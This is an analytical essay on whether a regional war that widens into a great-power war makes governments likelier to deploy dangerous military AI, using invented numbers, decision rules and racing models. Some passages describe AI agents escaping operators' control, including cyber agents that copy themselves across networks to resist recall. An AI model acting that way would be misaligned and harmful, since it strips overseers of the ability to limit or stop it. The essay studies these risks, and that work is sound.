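# Regional war, great-power war and the deployment of dangerous military AI

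## The path from a regional war to dangerous AI systems, and the terms used

Several countries already use AI decision-support systems, which sort battlefield information and recommend actions, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's overview *Artificial Intelligence*. Other military AI systems, some existing and some only imaginable, are so dangerous that a government might have them and still not use them. Research on catastrophic risk and research on how wars spread share the question of whether governments become more willing to deploy such systems when a regional war grows into a war between great powers. Governments might instead become more careful, or the larger war might change little because they would have deployed the systems anyway.

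One path to the deployment of a dangerous AI system starts with a war between India and Pakistan. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists the pair among conflicts with great-power patrons on opposite sides, with the United States behind India and China behind Pakistan. Suppose that both patrons send weapons, then satellite intelligence, then advisers, and that an Indian strike on an air base kills Chinese technicians. China shoots down an American surveillance aircraft that it blames for guiding the strike. The two navies exchange fire, and within weeks their main forces are fighting. One side has an AI system that can direct attacks on its own if it loses contact with headquarters. Its generals never trusted the system and kept it out of the war. But defeat would now be far worse for the government than the humiliation of a client state, so it switches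 the system on.

All of that is invented except the patrons, but the middle of the path has a recent parallel. In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that after Russia invaded Ukraine, people called for a no-fly zone over the country, which implicitly threatened a shooting war between American and Russian forces if anyone violated it.

### Wars, stakes and restraint

A *great power* is a state with worldwide military reach, today at least the United States, China and Russia. Writers differ on which states qualify. In *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Tse (2018) counted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which adds Britain and France.

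A *regional war* stays within one region and involves no direct fighting between great powers, though one may take part or several may arm the sides. Russia's war in Ukraine is a regional war by this definition, despite its size. A *great-power war* is direct, sustained fighting between the forces of two or more great powers, so a single exchange of fire between a Russian and an American aircraft would not count. *Widening* means that a regional war grows into a great-power war.

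*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity of a war or in the severity of the weapons used, whether or not new states join. A regional belligerent that starts using poison gas has escalated the war without widening it. The literature does not always make this distinction. For example, Kempkey and colleagues use "escalation" for the step to a direct clash between great powers, and their "non-great-power conflict" includes civil wars and fighting with non-state groups.

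*Stakes* are what decision-makers expect to lose if they lose the war, from a strip of territory to the state or their own lives. Because stakes depend on these expectations, a larger war does not always have higher stakes. A small state facing conquest in a regional war may have more at stake than a great power in a naval clash over an island. If a regional war widens, the stakes rise for the great powers that join, but they may already have been as high as possible for the country where the war began.

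*Restraint* is choosing not to deploy an available system that offers a military advantage, or deploying it only with limits. Holding back a system because it does not work is not restraint, but it is hard to tell from outside whether an army fears what a system would do or doubts that it would work. New military technology is often brittle, as *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) points out, and early accidents can make an army less enthusiastic about systems such as complex drone swarms.

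*Delegation* means handing a decision about using force to a machine or to a lower level of command. It comes in degrees, and a government can delegate a great deal without buying new equipment, by changing who or what may act without asking for approval.

### Four classes of dangerous system

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Dozens of countries defend their ships with fully autonomous guns that shoot at incoming missiles, and Maas and colleagues trace self-guiding weapons back to the sound-seeking torpedoes of the Second World War. A *dangerous system* is an AI system that could escape its operators' control, or whose use or failure could kill on a mass scale or trigger nuclear use. Autonomy alone does not make a weapon dangerous in this sense. Any threshold for "mass scale" is arbitrary, but Maas and colleagues set the minimum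 for a global catastrophe at one million deaths, within minutes to several years, across several regions of the world.

The most familiar class is weapons that choose their own targets, deployed in large numbers. A handful of people could launch thousands of cheap armed drones, each picking its own victims, and do far more harm than a single autonomous gun on a ship could. Even so, specialists in catastrophic risk have mostly doubted that these weapons would cause a global disaster by themselves. Maas and colleagues thought it unlikely in the near term, given what such weapons cost and how many of them anyone could produce, though that judgement may not hold if costs fall. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, also found it hard to describe a plausible way for the weapons to cause such a disaster directly, but expected their spread to raise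 the danger. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, puts the indirect danger first and calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" for great-power war, nuclear instability and accidents with advanced AI.

AI used in command and nuclear warning may never fire a weapon, but it affects what commanders believe and how long they have to think. Clarke and Whittlestone distinguish systems in the field, such as two automated border patrols that accidentally start shooting at each other, from systems at headquarters, such as a forecasting program that wrongly reports an imminent attack. Keeping a person in charge helps less than one would hope, because automation also speeds up and complicates the decisions left to that person. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, regards the integration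 of AI into nuclear command, control and communications as the most serious long-term risk in this area. Maas and colleagues likewise consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons significantly more likely than autonomous weapons to lead to a global catastrophe.

With automatic retaliation, a government decides in advance to strike back and leaves the timing to a machine. The system launches if sensors indicate an attack or if it loses contact with the leadership. Its advantage is that an enemy gains nothing by killing the leaders first, but a false alarm could trigger a launch. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, according to a Center for Defense Information count cited by Kempkey and colleagues. Someone had to assess each alarm before ruling it out. A machine with authority to launch would have to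 recognize every one as false.

General AI agents given military powers are the newest class. An agent here is software that pursues a goal over many steps and across many kinds of task. Its military powers might be access to secret networks, authority to issue orders, or permission to attack an enemy's computers. The characteristic danger is *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators can no longer predict, limit or stop. Dubber and Lazar, in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that autonomous cyber-weapons can resist containment in a way no physical weapon can, because they can copy themselves and plant redundant copies across networks. A government that can ground its drones may have no way to recall an agent that has spread. Kempkey and colleagues add that information, power and autonomy each make a badly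 aligned agent (one whose objectives differ from what its makers intended) more harmful, and an army would give an agent all three to make it useful. They count the July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a recent case of loss of control. It happened while OpenAI was evaluating its own models.

The classes overlap, since an agent could run a swarm or supply information to a warning system that triggers retaliation. The distinctions are still useful because a government might be willing to field one class of system but appalled by another.

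### Great-power war as a risk factor

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a collapse or lock-in from which humanity never recovers its prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be a lock-in. The two world wars killed tens of millions of people, but neither was close to being an existential catastrophe, so war deaths alone cannot justify worrying that a third could lead to one.

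It rests instead on the idea of a *risk factor*, something that need not cause a catastrophe itself but makes other catastrophes more likely. Ord used the term for great-power war in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and Tse had already compared such a war with tobacco in his 2018 talk. Smoking raises the rates of many diseases, so its total harm isn't visible in a count of deaths by disease. A great-power war could likewise raise the chances of nuclear winter, an engineered pandemic or an accident with advanced AI, and a list of separate dangers would leave out this effect.

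Ord suggested that ending great-power war might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk this century. He put the total risk at about 1 in 6, according to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours interview at the book's release, so a tenth of it would be more than one percentage point. *Great power conflict*, a problem profile also published by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, gives a guess of between 0.05% and 2% for the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century. The high end of that range is forty times the low end, which reflects how little anyone knows about the risk.

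Tse argued that war speeds up technological development and makes countries more willing to take risks to get there first, so they may skimp on AI safety work. His example was India, which developed nuclear weapons after its 1962 war with China. This supports the claim about developing dangerous technology, but the argument also needs countries to be willing to deploy it, and India has never used nuclear weapons in war. A country's willingness to develop a dangerous technology under threat may be weak evidence that it would deploy it.

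Two groups of writers have largely overlooked the narrower question about regional wars. Those who studied catastrophic risk from AI mostly considered future, highly capable systems from outside the defence sector. Maas and colleagues describe how this group looked to military technology for lessons by analogy, for instance on scientific secrecy or arms control. Kempkey and colleagues, who try to bring smaller wars back into the discussion, say that those who wrote about AI and war focused almost exclusively on great powers. They judge it somewhat likely that proxy wars and alliance commitments will make great-power war more probable as AI advances, though the effect may be small. They give no numerical estimate for loss of control because they consider the mechanisms too speculative.

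### The added risk as a product

A simple formula shows where people disagree. Write P( ) for the probability of whatever stands in the brackets. For a given regional war,

added risk = P(war widens) × [P(deployment in a great-power war) − P(deployment in the regional war)] × P(existential catastrophe given deployment)

"Deployment" means that at least one party fields a dangerous system at some point in the war. The term in square brackets is the difference that widening the war makes. We use a difference because widening does not cause the deployment of a system that somebody would have fielded in the regional war anyway.

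Some invented numbers show how it works. Say the war has a 5% chance of widening, the chance of deployment is 50% in a great-power war and 10% in the regional one, and a deployment has a 1% chance of ending in existential catastrophe. Then

0.05 × (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.01 = 0.0002

or 2 in 10,000. None of these figures is an estimate of anything. Any one of them could be wrong by a factor of ten, and if either the chance of widening or the chance of catastrophe is, so is the answer. With the same figures, the regional war would carry a risk of 0.1 × 0.01, or 10 in 10,000, even if it had no chance of widening. The possibility of widening lifts the total to 12.

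Kempkey and colleagues break the first factor down further. They multiply the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers become involved on opposite sides, the chance that this leads to a direct confrontation, and the chance that de-escalation fails. For a war already under way, only the three chances are multiplied. If they are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4 (also invented numbers), the result is the 0.05 used above.

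The formula assumes that the last factor is the same in both wars, which simplifies the calculation but is quite possibly false. A great power at war would probably field more capable systems than a regional state could, and field them close to large nuclear arsenals. If its deployments were twice as dangerous, at 2% against 1%, the added risk would be 0.05 × (0.5 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.01), or 4.5 in 10,000. But the regional state's deployments could instead be the more dangerous ones, since a fragile state worn down by a long war may be worse at noticing and stopping a system that has gone wrong. The four classes of system surely differ in this factor too, so a careful user would repeat the calculation for each.

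The formula also leaves out all other effects of a great-power war, including a nuclear exchange in which AI played no part and the loss of trust between governments, which Clarke and Whittlestone expect to make every other global danger harder to manage.

Three views of the subject imply different sizes for the bracket. If higher stakes weaken restraint, governments will field systems in a great-power war that they would have held back in a smaller one, and the bracket is large. If restraint holds when the stakes are highest, because that is when leaders most fear an uncontrollable weapon, the bracket is near zero or negative. If smaller wars and peacetime rivalry bring the deployments anyway, the bracket is small because its second term is already about as large as its first. The figures below are also invented, and they keep the 5% chance of widening and the 1% chance of catastrophe.

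| View | Chance of deployment, regional war | Chance of deployment, great-power war | Added risk from widening | Risk if the war could not widen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes wear down restraint | 0.10 | 0.80 | 3.5 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Restraint holds at the highest stakes | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.25 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| A wider war adds little | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.25 in 10,000 | 70 in 10,000 |

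The bottom row has the smallest positive addition but by far the largest total, so someone who thinks a wider war adds little may be the most alarmed of the three.

Kempkey and colleagues raise three possibilities about smaller wars without choosing among them. Time pressure and scarcity might push an army to deploy AI before it is safe. Commanders might instead prefer slower, predictable systems because a failure in battle would be ruinous. Or ordinary competition over AI might produce the same haste without a war.

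## The view that higher stakes wear down restraint

On this view, even a government that had carefully assessed a system and found the danger appalling could still use it if the alternative was losing the war. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) imagine military leaders who estimate a 10% chance of losing control over superhuman AI if they make their weapons more autonomous, and a 99% chance of losing the war if they don't. People at war often believe they are fighting for their existence, so "rational actors may accept an otherwise unthinkable 10 percent chance of human extinction".

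Hendrycks returned to the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the earlier paper's comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who reasoned the same way about AI might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. Leaders have tolerated risks of that size before, if President Kennedy really put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even.

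War could also make a dangerous system harder to do without. Once AI speeds up one side's operations, people on the other side no longer have time to assess what is happening, and their commanders hand more decisions to machines to keep up. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with an invented story in which military leaders on all sides know from the start that an automated system could retaliate against an attack that never happened. They would prefer less automation, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back, so they phase out human control bit by bit until one system makes that mistake.

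Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, made a related argument about peacetime in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He accepted the case for having better technology than any adversary, but expected the pursuit of it to bring accidents, sabotage and unplanned effects, so that the American security establishment would lose control of what it created a number of times. Having superior weapons may deter an attack but does not prevent accidents, and rivals who acquire the same technology may spend less on safety.

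Danzig's argument does not depend on war, so it supports a claim about stakes only indirectly. It does suggest that knowing the dangers is not enough to stop a military. Danzig himself is a small example, since he expects accidents but evidently still wants the military to move faster. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that the Defense Department did not need a wake-up call about AI but did need "to get out of bed".

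### How much risk is worth taking

A short calculation shows how large a risk the argument would justify. Let victory cost a leader 0, defeat L and catastrophe C, on whatever scale the leader uses. Without the dangerous system the chance of winning is q, so the expected cost of the war is (1 − q)L. The system adds d to the chance of winning. It also carries a chance r of a catastrophe that replaces the war's outcome, since it hardly matters who was winning if civilisation collapses. With the system, the expected cost is

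rC + (1 − r)(1 − q − d)L

Deployment pays when this is less than (1 − q)L. Rearranging gives

r < r*, where r* = dL / (C − L(1 − q − d))

The threshold r* is the largest risk of catastrophe that the leader would find worth taking.

Suppose each side is equally likely to win the war (q = 0.5), the system raises a leader's chance of winning by ten percentage points (d = 0.1), and catastrophe does 1000 units of harm. If defeat means losing an island and does 10 units of harm, the acceptable risk of catastrophe (r*) is about 0.1%. If defeat does 500 units of harm, r* is 6.25%, and if it does 1000, r* is 16.7%. These inputs are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. The acceptable risk rises roughly in proportion to the stakes at first and then faster, because a leader who faces a terrible defeat has less to lose by risking a catastrophe.

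In the last case, defeat means death for a leader who cares about little besides surviving. A catastrophe is no worse for this leader than losing, so only the chance of winning matters. That chance is 50% without the system. With the system, it is 60% multiplied by the probability that no catastrophe happens, which comes to 50% if the risk of catastrophe is one in six. At any lower risk, deploying the system improves the leader's prospects, even though everyone else on Earth shares the risk.

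Taken literally, "Better dead than Red" means that defeat is worse than catastrophe. At L = 1500, the threshold is 37.5%. At L = 2000, it reaches 100%, because an even chance of defeat is then as bad as certain catastrophe.

The rule also shows which systems matter if a war widens. If the harm from defeat is 10 in the regional war and 500 in the great-power war, a government would use a system with a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe in both wars, and would not use a system with a 20% risk in either. Widening changes the decision only for systems with risks between about 0.1% and 6.25%. It can therefore make a large difference only if some of the available systems fall in that range, or if leaders think they do.

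The 10% risk that Hendrycks and colleagues describe falls outside this range. But the leaders in their scenario expect almost certain defeat rather than an even war, and that can change the answer a great deal. The table gives r* for different chances of winning without the system, assuming the system raises the chance by ten percentage points in every case.

| Cost of defeat (catastrophe costs 1000) | 50% chance of winning | 10% chance of winning | 1% chance of winning |
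|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 6.25% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| 1000 | 16.7% | 50% | 91% |

A leader who is about to lose a war has reason to take extreme risks if everything is at stake, but almost no more reason to gamble than a leader in an even fight if the stakes are minor. The danger therefore comes from high stakes and a losing position together, and a great power that is comfortably winning a very large war might not use its most dangerous systems.

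The example from Hendrycks and colleagues also leaves out how much the system would improve the chance of winning. If it raised that chance from 1% to 50%, a 10% risk of extinction would be worth taking for anyone who thought defeat about a fifth as bad as extinction. If it raised the chance only to 11%, defeat would have to be more than half as bad as extinction. It would be strange for a country to believe that about most wars, even ones it is losing badly, though less strange for a leader who expects to be killed if defeated.

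### Gambling for resurrection

Political scientists say leaders are "gambling for resurrection" when they take long odds because they expect to be punished for defeat. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treated this as a problem between a public and its agent, a head of state who is supposed to act for the public but knows far more than it does about how a foreign intervention is going. Suppose the public removes leaders who lose wars, and a leader can see privately that the war is going badly. Settling now would be best for the country but would end the leader's career. Fighting on will probably make the defeat worse, but the leader would lose office after either a settlement or a worse defeat, and fighting on leaves some chance of victory.

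In the rule, L is different for the leader and the country. The harm from losing a distant war might be 10 for the country and 1000 for a leader who expects to be executed. In an even war, the country should then accept at most a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, while its leader would accept a risk more than 160 times as high.

In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans asked which leaders are in this position. Elected leaders who lose a war usually lose only their office. Dictators with an efficient secret police can often survive a modest defeat. The leaders with most reason to gamble run governments somewhere in between, repressive enough to have made enemies but too weak to suppress them. They can expect exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat, so a crushing one would leave them little worse off. Goemans's best-known case is Germany in the First World War.

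This is good support for a link between personal stakes and long odds, but much weaker support for a link between the size of a war and long odds, because a leader can have as much to lose in a small war as in a large one. On Goemans's account, the type of government matters a great deal, and widening a regional war does not change any country's type of government. It might bring in another leader whose survival is at risk, but it might equally bring in leaders who could survive defeat.

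A leader's willingness to take ordinary gambles also may not extend to gambling with human survival. A leader who sacrifices another hundred thousand soldiers for a slim chance of victory does not lose his own children if the gamble fails, but a global catastrophe could kill them. If he minds everyone else's death even twice as much as his own, C is 3000 when L is 1000, and the threshold in an even war drops from 16.7% to 3.8%, which is still alarming. But he also needs officers to carry out the order, and many of them can expect to survive a defeat that he would not.

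### Supreme emergency

Gambling for resurrection gives leaders a selfish motive, but the philosopher Michael Walzer described circumstances in which breaking the rules of war might be morally defensible. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he argued that armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Churchill. The danger must be close and of an exceptional kind, which rules out the prospect of an ordinary defeat, and there must be no other way to resist it. Walzer had in mind conquest by Nazi Germany, which meant enslavement or extermination for whole peoples. He thought that Britain's bombing of German cities might have met these conditions while Britain had no other means of fighting back, but not later in the war.

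Walzer wrote the book to defend limits on war, yet even he allowed this exception when a community's survival was at stake. Wartime governments could easily use this argument, because they routinely describe the enemy as a threat to the nation's existence, and no outside judge rules on whether the danger is close enough or terrible enough before they act.

Walzer's argument fits dangerous AI badly, though. He was weighing a grave wrong to enemy civilians against the survival of the people it would save. An AI system that escapes control threatens the people it was meant to save, as well as neutral countries. A government that accepted a 10% chance of human extinction to save its citizens would also be accepting a 10% chance of killing them.

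### When both sides have the system

Suppose the rival has an identical system. Defeat does 500 units of harm, and each deployment carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, which is below the 6.25% threshold. If only one side deploys, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% and the other side's falls to 40%. If both deploy, the advantages cancel out but both risks remain, so the chance of catastrophe is 9.75%. The table gives the expected harm to one side.

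| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | 250 | 335 |
| This side deploys | 240 | 323 |

Each side does better by deploying, whatever the other does. Yet when both deploy, they end up at 323 instead of 250, with nearly a one in ten chance of catastrophe and no military gain. Hendrycks and colleagues call such situations collective action problems, in which individually rational choices lead to disaster.

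The table provides a partial answer to the objection that the advantage d is worthless because the enemy will soon deploy too. The advantage does disappear, but a side that holds back after the enemy has deployed has a 40% chance of winning, which gives it a reason to deploy as well. The objection is stronger when each side can see what the other is doing and would hold back if the other did. Then the choice is between 250 and 323, and both should refrain. That condition is hard to meet for AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities as one counts planes or missiles, and current assessments are imprecise and often wrong. A government that only suspects its rival of having deployed already faces the choice in the table's right-hand column.

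### Two models of racing

Two formal models include a rival from the start. Both measure hostility by *enmity*, written e, which is the harm from losing to a rival divided by the harm from a disaster (L/C in the rule above).

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, set at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

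Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth se. But with all teams equally safe, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε of risk for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

s = μ/(en)

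or full safety if μ is at least en. With two teams and μ = 0.5, there is no risk of disaster at an enmity of 0.25. The risk is 50% at an enmity of 0.5 and 75% at an enmity of 1. With five teams and maximum enmity it is 90%.

Hostility in this model makes a race dangerous only when μ is less than en, so cutting corners has to give a real advantage. If capability matters enough (say μ = 2 with two teams), even the most hostile teams take full precautions. This matches the rule, in which a small d keeps the acceptable risk small.

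The result changes when the teams know everyone's capability. Let Δ be the leading team's margin over the second. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. The leader therefore takes more risk when its lead is narrow, and can be completely safe only if its lead is at least e. For two teams with μ = 0.5 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 75% when neither team knows any capabilities to 83% when both know each other's and their own, so good spying could make a race like this more dangerous.

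*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, adds the option of waiting. Two states compete to use a new technology for a decisive advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most capable version carries a risk δ₀ of a disaster that harms both states, and deploying a version one level below that carries a smaller risk δ₁. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can use it safely. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses and 0 if it wins.

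The important case is a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1. The laggard can deploy now at the higher risk, or wait until it catches up and deploy something equally powerful at the lower risk. Its choice depends on its enmity multiplied by what Stafford and colleagues call low-tech performance, the chance that a level-1 deployment ends the contest in a given period, whether by victory or by disaster. Call this product ep. When δ₁ is small, δ₀ is moderate, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough, there are three outcomes:

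- If ep is no more than 2δ₁, neither state deploys until one has mastered the technology, and there is no disaster.
- If ep is above 2δ₁ but no higher than a threshold τ, the laggard waits. If it catches up, both states deploy the weaker, safer version, so the overall risk is higher in a close race than when one state is behind.
- If ep is above τ, the laggard cuts corners and deploys early, and the overall risk falls if it catches up.

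Hostility alone is therefore not enough to make a state deploy early. A bitter enemy whose early version hardly works will wait, and so will a capable state that could live with its rival's victory. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but they think Russia might. In one of their numerical examples, the lower risk δ₁ is 1% and the higher risk δ₀ is 11%, so the first boundary is at 2% and τ lies between 2% and 15%. If low-tech performance is 14% and enmity is 0.1, their product is 1.4%, which is below the first boundary, and nobody deploys early.

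The two models seem to disagree about close races. When capabilities are known, a narrow lead is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model, while in Stafford and colleagues' model a close race can be safer than one with a laggard. The difference comes from how each model treats the team that is behind. In the older model, that team gives up once the gap is wide enough, and catching up doesn't make its technology safer. In the newer one, the laggard can still win from behind, and the knowledge it gains by catching up also reduces the risk.

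A country that is losing a war and has a working system its engineers barely understand looks more like Stafford and colleagues' laggard. Rendall and colleagues similarly worry that automating nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Even a leader in no danger of losing may abandon restraint in response to the laggard's desperation, deploying a riskier version sooner to end the contest before the laggard causes a disaster.

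Neither model includes an actual war, so the most important assumption here, that fighting raises enmity, comes from outside them. It is plausible, but neither model estimates how much enmity would rise. Both also exclude enmity above 1, which leaves out leaders who would rather die than live under a rival's rule. Stafford and colleagues concentrate on the least dangerous equilibrium, so real rivals who fail to coordinate could end up in a more dangerous one.

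Safety research can backfire. Under the rule, a government that would lose 500 if defeated in an even war keeps a system in storage when it carries a 7% risk of catastrophe. If engineers reduce that risk to 6%, the government switches the system on, and the risk of catastrophe rises from zero to 6%. Stafford and colleagues find the same effect, which they call risk compensation. In their example with an enmity of 0.3, the states hold back from their riskiest versions when those carry a risk above about 20%, but use them at every stage of the race when the risk is below about 17%. Safety research is more likely to help between bitter enemies, because they would have deployed the system anyway.

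### Misjudged risks and exaggerated stakes

A leader must estimate r to apply the rule, and the estimate may be bad. Danzig concluded in a report for CNAS that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of losing control over new military technologies. A leader with a threshold of 6.25% who believes the risk is 2% will deploy the system even if the true figure is 10%. A leader who overestimates the risk could instead keep a fairly safe system in storage, so ignorance does not automatically favour deployment.

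Deployment is more likely when several governments decide separately, because the least cautious one can deploy whatever the others decide. This problem is usually called the "unilateralist's curse", and Rendall and colleagues apply the term to the development of advanced AI. Suppose a system is too dangerous to use, and each government has an independent 20% chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to use it anyway. The chance that at least one deploys is 36% with two governments and 67% with five. A war that draws in more states with dangerous systems could therefore raise the chance of deployment even if the stakes didn't rise for any of them. However, great powers may have better engineers than regional states, and allies who share their assessments would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real increase could be smaller.

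Leaders also have to guess the advantage d, and a commander who doubts that a system will work has little reason to risk using it. The opposing view starts from this point.

How high the stakes are is also a matter of judgement, and people with an interest in deployment can try to influence it. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards for military AI. They want democratic institutions to decide how much risk is acceptable. Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. During the nuclear arms race, Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose no one to more than about a one in 10,000 annual risk of death. High stakes between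 the superpowers evidently did not lower every safety standard, although Starr's limit applied to power stations and the superpowers accepted far greater dangers from their weapons.

Rendall and colleagues likewise doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who concluded that people and organisations associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. They also note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it expected a Chinese lead to be ruinous. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

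On this view, restraint depends on how high the leader believes the stakes are, so exaggerated stakes would lower it just as real ones do. That weakens the link between a wider war and lower restraint, because a government could convince itself during a small war, or in peacetime, that losing to a rival would be nearly as bad as extinction. A great-power war would make that belief easier to spread and riskier for an official to dispute. Khlaaf and West report Starr's view that military organisations and autocratic governments tended to set their tolerance for risk with the regime's survival in mind. In such a government, the officials who estimate how bad defeat would be may be the ones who would personally suffer from it.

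## The view that restraint holds when the stakes are highest

The opposing view is that leaders become more careful with dangerous systems as a war becomes more serious. A government can survive a serious AI failure in a small intervention abroad, but perhaps not in a war against another great power. The arguments for this view concern the reliability of the systems, the enemy's ability to retaliate, the behaviour of leaders in a crisis and the value of human judgment. They apply much more strongly to nuclear launch than to drones or cyber agents.

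### Weapons that obey

Commanders want weapons that work as directed. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the US Defense Department in 2020 and NATO in 2021 included reliability and governability in their principles for military AI. The American principle of governability includes having a way to switch the system off.

It is tempting to add that an unpredictable weapon costs more when more is at stake. It does, but a weapon that works is also worth more. Suppose a system fails with probability f. If it works, it raises the chance of winning by g, and if it fails, it lowers that chance by h. The net gain, which is the d in the decision rule, is

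d = (1 − f)g − fh

This is positive only if f is less than g/(g + h). That condition does not depend on how bad defeat would be, so higher stakes alone give a commander no reason to be more cautious about malfunctions, as long as the only harm a malfunction can cause is losing the war.

The enemy's skill does make a difference. Suppose a system raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points when it works and lowers it by thirty when it fails. It is then worth using only if it fails less than 25% of the time. Against a weak regional opponent it might fail 10% of the time, for an average gain of six points. A great power that can jam its signals and feed it false data might push the failure rate to 30%, and using it would then reduce the chance of winning by two points on average. A commander should leave that system in storage however terrible defeat would be, though this would not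 count as restraint.

There are good reasons to expect military AI to fail often against a great power. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, points out that commercial AI depends on plentiful data and frequent practice, while wars are rare and confusing. He cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions, because the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of battle. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. The US military flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, and people left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile defence system would fight a war of 30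 to 90 minutes, which is too short for such repairs.

By the same reasoning, the argument is weak for a weapon used every day for three years, since engineers can correct a drone's software between raids. Jamming can even favour autonomy, because it cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can't pick its own targets may then be useless.

The argument is also weaker for a side that is losing. A country with only a 5% chance of winning can lose at most five percentage points if the system fails. Even at the 30% failure rate that made the system not worth using in the example above, using it would raise this country's chance of winning by 5.5 points on average.

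Militaries also make bad bets on new methods, especially under strain. Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, concluded that innovation is most likely to harm a military when its commitments outstrip its resources. Officers in that position fear that their service can no longer do its job, so they become receptive to radical proposals, interpret limited test results favorably and rush the vetting. To make room for the new capability, they also cut older ones that worked.

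Kuo's main example is the British army between the world wars, which had growing commitments and a shrinking budget. It built armoured brigades almost entirely out of tanks and expected them to fight with very little help from infantry or artillery. The German army was under less strain and fitted tanks into methods it already had. When the two met in North Africa in 1941 and 1942, the British did badly until they returned to coordinating infantry and artillery much as they had in 1918. They won at El Alamein after two months of retraining in the older methods.

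Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, adds two American comparisons, one of them on preparations for strategic air warfare before the Korean War. The United States was also trying to do more with less at the time. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, the country had shrunk its armed forces by some 85% by 1947 and then had to make credible commitments in Europe and Asia without a wartime military.

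This is a serious reply to the claim that commanders avoid unreliable systems, but Kuo studied only peacetime innovation. In a war, combat soon shows which methods work, and a great-power war would probably bring an army more money and recruits. Kuo's cases therefore don't show that armies gamble more as a war grows, only that an army can enter a war without a good alternative to an unreliable system. If the army has cut its intelligence staff to pay for an AI system, a commander who distrusts the system may have to use it anyway.

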